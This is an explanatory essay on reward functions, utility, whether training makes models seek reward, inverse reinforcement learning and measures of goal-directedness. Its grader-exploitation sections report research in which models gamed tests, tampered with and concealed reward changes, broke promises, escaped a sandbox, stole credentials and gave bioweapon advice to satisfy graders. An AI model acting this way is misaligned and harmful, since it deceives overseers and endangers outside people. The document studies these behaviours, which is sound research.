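In *Utility versus Reward function* (2018), Stuart Armstrong worked out when a reward function and a utility function lead to the same choices. The reward depends on the agent's history of actions and observations and need not be Markov, while the utility depends on the whole world, including parts the agent never observes.

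If the agent will take a known, finite number of steps, the translation works in both directions. Adding up the rewards along a world's history gives that world's utility. Converting a utility into rewards involves choosing any comparison policy and calculating the agent's expected utility after each step, assuming it follows that policy from then on. The reward for each step is the change in this expected utility, so the rewards add up to the final expected utility minus the initial one, which the agent cannot affect.

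However, the equivalence does not make the thermometer reading a safe reward. If the comparison policy is to do nothing and we ignore the cost of energy, heating the room raises the expected utility from −4 to 0, so the reward is 4. Warming the thermometer leaves the expected utility at −4, so the reward is 0, even though the reading is 20 °C in both cases. The rewards can differ because the history includes the agent's actions. A circuit that receives only the reading cannot compute the reward. Armstrong also requires exact probabilities, which no real agent or designer can guarantee.

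Without a limit on the number of steps, every bounded, discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but a bounded utility function may have no equivalent reward function of this kind. Suppose the utility is 1 if the heater stays on for ever and 0 if the device switches it off. If the comparison policy is certain to switch the heater off eventually, the expected utility is 0 after every finite history. All the rewards are then 0, although leaving the heater on for ever has a utility of 1.

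A comparison policy that never switches the heater off gives the right ranking, but the penalty for switching it off at step t must be 1/γᵗ to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 194 at step 50 and grows without limit as t increases. This illustrates another of Armstrong's results, that a bounded utility may need unbounded rewards.

### What training on a reward produces

The agents in these arguments maximise something by construction, whereas reinforcement learning only adjusts a neural network's policy. One view is that a policy trained on a reward will come to seek that reward. Another is that the reward only shapes the policy, by strengthening whatever computations preceded the reward.

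Alex Turner defended the second view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice and pick up rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would strengthen its tendency to do so again, and that less rubbish would end up in bins as a result, so a robot that cares about putting rubbish in bins has no reason to press it.

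Selecting policies for high reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, so it does not determine whether the system aims at the signal or the outcome. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it above all else. Similarly, if our device could not warm its thermometer directly during training, a policy of heating the room would have earned the same rewards as a policy of raising the reading, and we could not tell from the rewards which one the device learned.

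*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a policy may change its behaviour when new options appear. An AI might have no chance to tamper with its rewards during training, but later work out which mechanism they came from and take control of it. The paper compares this to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that knows its own strength. Turner would reply that this assumes the bear values fish above anything it learned to do.

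Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the best policy for its reward, but they typically require the learner to explore every action, which could destroy a real robot. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner also mentioned, but did not analyse, the difficulty that language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

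### Models that exploit their graders

During training, a program called a grader or verifier often scores a language model's answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. Each run used only 320 responses, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
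| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

This result is clear evidence that reward shapes a policy, because training strengthened the model's existing tendency to exploit the fault. But a model could exploit the fault without representing that a verifier exists, so the result does not show that the model sought reward.

Coding agents also exploit tests without being specially trained to. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave them programming problems in a setting where they could easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly exploited the tests in such ways. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model that could edit its evaluator replaced the checks in the test function with print statements that always passed. This is literally reward function tampering, but a model might do it because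 it had learned to make tests pass, even if the resulting number was not its goal.

In 2024, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat, beginning with flattery. In the final step, a model could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward. Some models did this without being trained on that step, and altered a file to hide the change. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they tampered in less than 1% of cases, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. The low rate fits Turner's view, but the tampering shows that cheating can spread to the reward function itself.

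*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger experiment from August 2026 with more serious results. Anthropic trained a large model on many of its production environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. These actions suggest that the model pursued high scores in unfamiliar ways, well beyond repeating a habit that training had rewarded. Anthropic considers the experiment a plausible picture of what could happen if it trained a model without its usual precautions.

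Such generalisation is not inevitable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in some contexts, and sometimes found new ways to do so, but did not become broadly misaligned. What it learned generalised little beyond seeking success or reward when that was fairly easy.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task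 by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences.

The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want, because models inferred one from the other. A model that learned only what the grader rewards might conclude that its developers want the same thing, and follow the grader to please them.

In the main test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, neither of which had received safety training.

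| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. Similar experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents put two of those three in conflict with each other, the models' behaviour changed much less.

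Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. They measured how far each model's programming style moved towards whatever the grader was said to prefer. The cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

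These results support the claim that training can produce a policy that seeks reward, at least in some settings. If reward had only strengthened fixed habits, new beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. The results do not show that the models were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also completed the task. A direct test would offer the models a high score for leaving the task undone.

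The method worked reliably only after extensive adjustments to the documents, and training on them may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

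The models received no reward during these tests, so they could act only on what they believed the grader would approve. In this they resembled Hibbard's agent, which evaluates outcomes in a model of the world, except that the outcome was the grader's approval. A system that evaluates outcomes can therefore still seek reward, because a high reward can be the outcome its policy has learned to pursue.

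A model might want approval for its own sake, or because it helps protect some other goal, for example by preventing developers from retraining the model. Højmark and colleagues cannot tell these motives apart, since both make a model follow its beliefs about the grader. The two motives could lead to different behaviour without oversight. A model that used approval to protect another goal would have no reason to satisfy a grader that could no longer affect that goal, while a model that valued approval itself might try to take control of the grader.

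## Can a system's goal be recovered from its behaviour?

Any system's behaviour fits many different goals. If every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. A reward for doing whatever the system already does also fits that behaviour. An observer can therefore test the claim that a system maximises a reward only after limiting what the reward can depend on.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for its reward function, either to copy a skill or to find out what an animal is maximising. Stuart Russell raised this problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which he and Andrew Ng published in 2000, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One trivial answer is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. To avoid such answers, the early methods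 chose a reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by a wide margin.

An observer who restricts the possible rewards can discover that the restriction is wrong. The bus manager in Rawat's survey keeps an engine while its mileage is low and replaces it when its mileage is high. Suppose an observer assumes that the reward depends only on mileage. If low mileage gave more reward, the manager should replace the engine every period, because only a replacement is certain to have low mileage. If high mileage gave more reward, the manager should never replace a high-mileage engine. Only a constant reward fits the manager's behaviour, and it would fit any other policy too. The observer can conclude that the manager cares about something besides mileage, such as the price of an engine.

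### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964, Kalman asked the same question about controllers: given a control law, which costs does it minimise? Consider a chemical reactor that produces more heat the hotter it gets. If x is its deviation from the desired temperature and u is the control, let

ẋ = x + u, with u = −kx.

Then ẋ = (1 − k)x, so the deviation dies away for any k above 1. Now suppose the controller minimises the total of qx² + u² over a very long period. In the Riccati equation from the first section, F, G and R are all 1, Q is q, and P has settled to a constant. The equation becomes

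0 = 2P − P² + q.

The best control is u = −Px, so k = P and

q = k² − 2k = k(k − 2).

A controller with k between 1 and 2 therefore needs a negative q. With k = 1.5, q is −0.75, which would mean that the engineer wanted deviations. The reason is clearer from the totals for a reactor that starts one degree off:

| k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 | 3.125 | −0.94 |
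| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The controller with k = 1.5 works, but it corrects so weakly that the deviation lasts longer, and it ends up using more effort than the controller with k = 2. It does worse on both counts, so no cost of this form with q at or above zero can favour it. The controller with k = 3 uses more effort than the one with k = 2 but leaves less deviation, which is worthwhile if q is 3. With q = 0, k = 2 is the cheapest way to keep the reactor stable. (Without the requirement of stability, doing nothing would cost nothing.)

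The result depends on restricting the cost to the form qx² + u², which excludes any product of x and u. Without that restriction, the cost could be (u + 1.5x)², which is never negative and which the controller with k = 1.5 keeps at exactly zero. Choosing this cost is equivalent to rewarding a system for doing whatever it does.

The same restriction rules out much less for the heated room, which returns to 20 °C by itself. The room follows ẋ = −0.75x + u, and the same calculation gives q = k² + 1.5k. Kalman's device has k = 0.5, which gives q = 1, the weight the engineer chose. But every positive k corresponds to some positive q, so the restriction rules out only devices that heat the room when it is already too warm.

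Kalman found a general condition for linear systems with a single control and constant quadratic costs. A stable control law is optimal if and only if its *return difference* has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. For the reactor, its absolute value at frequency ω is

√[(ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1)],

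which is at least 1 at every frequency only if k is at least 2. With k = 1.5 it falls to 0.5 at frequency zero. Suppose an operator adds a constant push to the control, which moves the reactor to a new resting temperature. If the control is 1% stronger than its specification, the size of that move changes by about 2%, so feedback has magnified the error. With k = 3 it changes by only 0.5%.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

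These methods assume that the system pursues its goal well. The assumption can allow for randomness, and random choices are informative because their probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

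r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer who knows the policy π and the temperature τ still does not know the values V, and so can recover the reward only up to one free number for each state, the same freedom that potential-based shaping allows. If the observer also sees the agent pursue the same reward with a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant.

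Observing an agent in more environments does not help identify its goal if the observer does not know how the agent reasons. Suppose a householder comes home to a cold room and turns the thermostat up to 30 °C. She may want the room at 30 °C, or she may want it at 20 °C and wrongly believe that a higher setting heats the room faster.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even then, any reward function fits the policy when combined with a suitable planner. Their examples include:

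- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward;
- a reward for doing what the policy does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward;
- the true reward with its sign reversed, and a planner that reverses the sign again before acting.

In the third description, the householder hates comfort but is extremely bad at avoiding it. A machine that tried to help her without assuming anything about her planner could do great harm. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return, and whatever the machine did, its regret under some reward function would be at least half of the largest possible.

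Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to compute it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The first two descriptions above add only a few instructions to a program for the policy, which makes them about as simple as possible. Reversing two signs also adds very little, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

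The true description is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. One possible reply to the first two examples is that if the shortest way to compute a person's policy is to plan towards a goal, the program inside the trivial descriptions will also contain that goal. An observer could look for it there, but would still need some way to recognise it.

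### Interventions and assumptions

An experimenter can learn more by changing the situation than by watching. Abel and Ho describe *reward devaluation*, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. For example, an experimenter might move the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it was pursuing water. If it keeps going there, it may be following a habit.

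We could run a similar experiment on the householder by explaining to her that the heater gives out the same heat at any setting above the room's temperature. If she then chose 20 °C, that would suggest she had made a mistake before, but only if we assume that true information usually helps people get what they want. We need this assumption because Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. Her response to the explanation is part of her policy, and a planner that ignores its reward could also produce it.

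Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasoning well and cannot come from observation alone. Some earlier methods assumed that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred their preferences and the strength of the bias together. Another approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. However, in one experiment on Allais's choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

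### When is it right to attribute a goal?

In *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour from the physics of its parts (the physical stance), from what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as wanting 20 °C and believing that the room is at 18 °C (the intentional stance).

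MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. The observer first proposes a utility function. For each level of competence, there is a most random policy that achieves that level of expected utility. For a single decision it has the Boltzmann-rational form, with a higher β for greater competence. The score compares the best of these policies with a random guess at predicting what the system does:

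score = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

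Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour perfectly when β is negative. The score therefore measures how strongly behaviour depends on a goal, but not whether the system seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

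They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The score fell as they made the agent act at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the method could search for a utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a utility for reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

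A search of this kind could end up with the trivial reward for doing whatever the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from the utility function, so that it depends only on other variables, such as the agent's position. If actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A low score can also mean that the observer chose the wrong variables. The method requires the observer to run different policies in the environment. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different places.

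Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure of goal-directedness is objective. One of their objections is that in a grid with no cheese, every policy is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. But every policy then scores 0, which seems right, since the behaviour provides no evidence either way.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goals can be described at different levels of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these goals could have a different utility function. Experiments can separate some of them, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but there is always a more specific goal to test. Other agents make goal-directedness harder to calculate. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move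 depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency in general. It gives four conditions for being an agent: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it observes. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" could be said to have the goal of outputting "20 °C", and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling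 downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a principle about which goals count. The paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame* and leaves open how to choose one.

Some answers are still better than others. Once an engineer has chosen the form qx² + u² with q at or above zero, the controller with k = 1.5 fails the test no matter who carries it out. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can still measure it. Dennett's criterion could help choose between frames, because some predict much more than others. Treating a rat as wanting water predicts where it will go when someone moves the water, whereas treating a rock as wanting to roll downhill adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

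### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Nobody writes down a utility function for a language model, but researchers can study its preferences by asking it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose "A" or "B" for pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would count as indifferent.

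They then gave each outcome x a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the equation

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μ_y)/√(σₓ² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Unlike a zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour, these utilities could have failed to fit. The method uses 1,000 numbers, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers could test the utilities on choices they had not used to fit them. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected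 utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, some of them disturbing. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Exchange rates like this depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and a consistent order does not guarantee consistent sizes. Suppose a model's answers put A $10 above B, B $10 above C, and A $50 above C. The order is consistent, but no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

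Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models judge the sizes of preferences consistently. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes, then asked how much the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Given the prices, the answers to the first question determine what the answers to the second should be. If a flight worth $400 to the person costs $300 and one worth $350 costs $200, the $200 flight is the better deal by $50, so its price would have to rise by $50. The two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts that did not average out over repeated questions. No single dollar utility could reproduce them, even with a separate value for every item.

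These answers were about someone else's preferences, so they do not directly contradict the finding that models rank outcomes consistently. The test also assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. Still, the result is a reason to distrust precise exchange rates based on only one type of question.

A consistent ranking might also have little to do with what a model tries to achieve. Answering "A" in a questionnaire does not bring about outcome A, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore gave models a reason to work for the outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four types of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and never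 less than 88.9%.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges, who were also language models, compared two entries without knowing what either prompt had promised. The table shows how often they preferred the first version, leaving out ties:

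| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Appeals for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were capable of doing better. One possible explanation is that even the low-ranked outcomes were worth working for, since three of the four types involved saving lives. Another is that the models did not believe the promise, although their work did get worse when the outcomes were harmful.

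Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A fitted utility may therefore predict what a model recommends better than what it will work to achieve.
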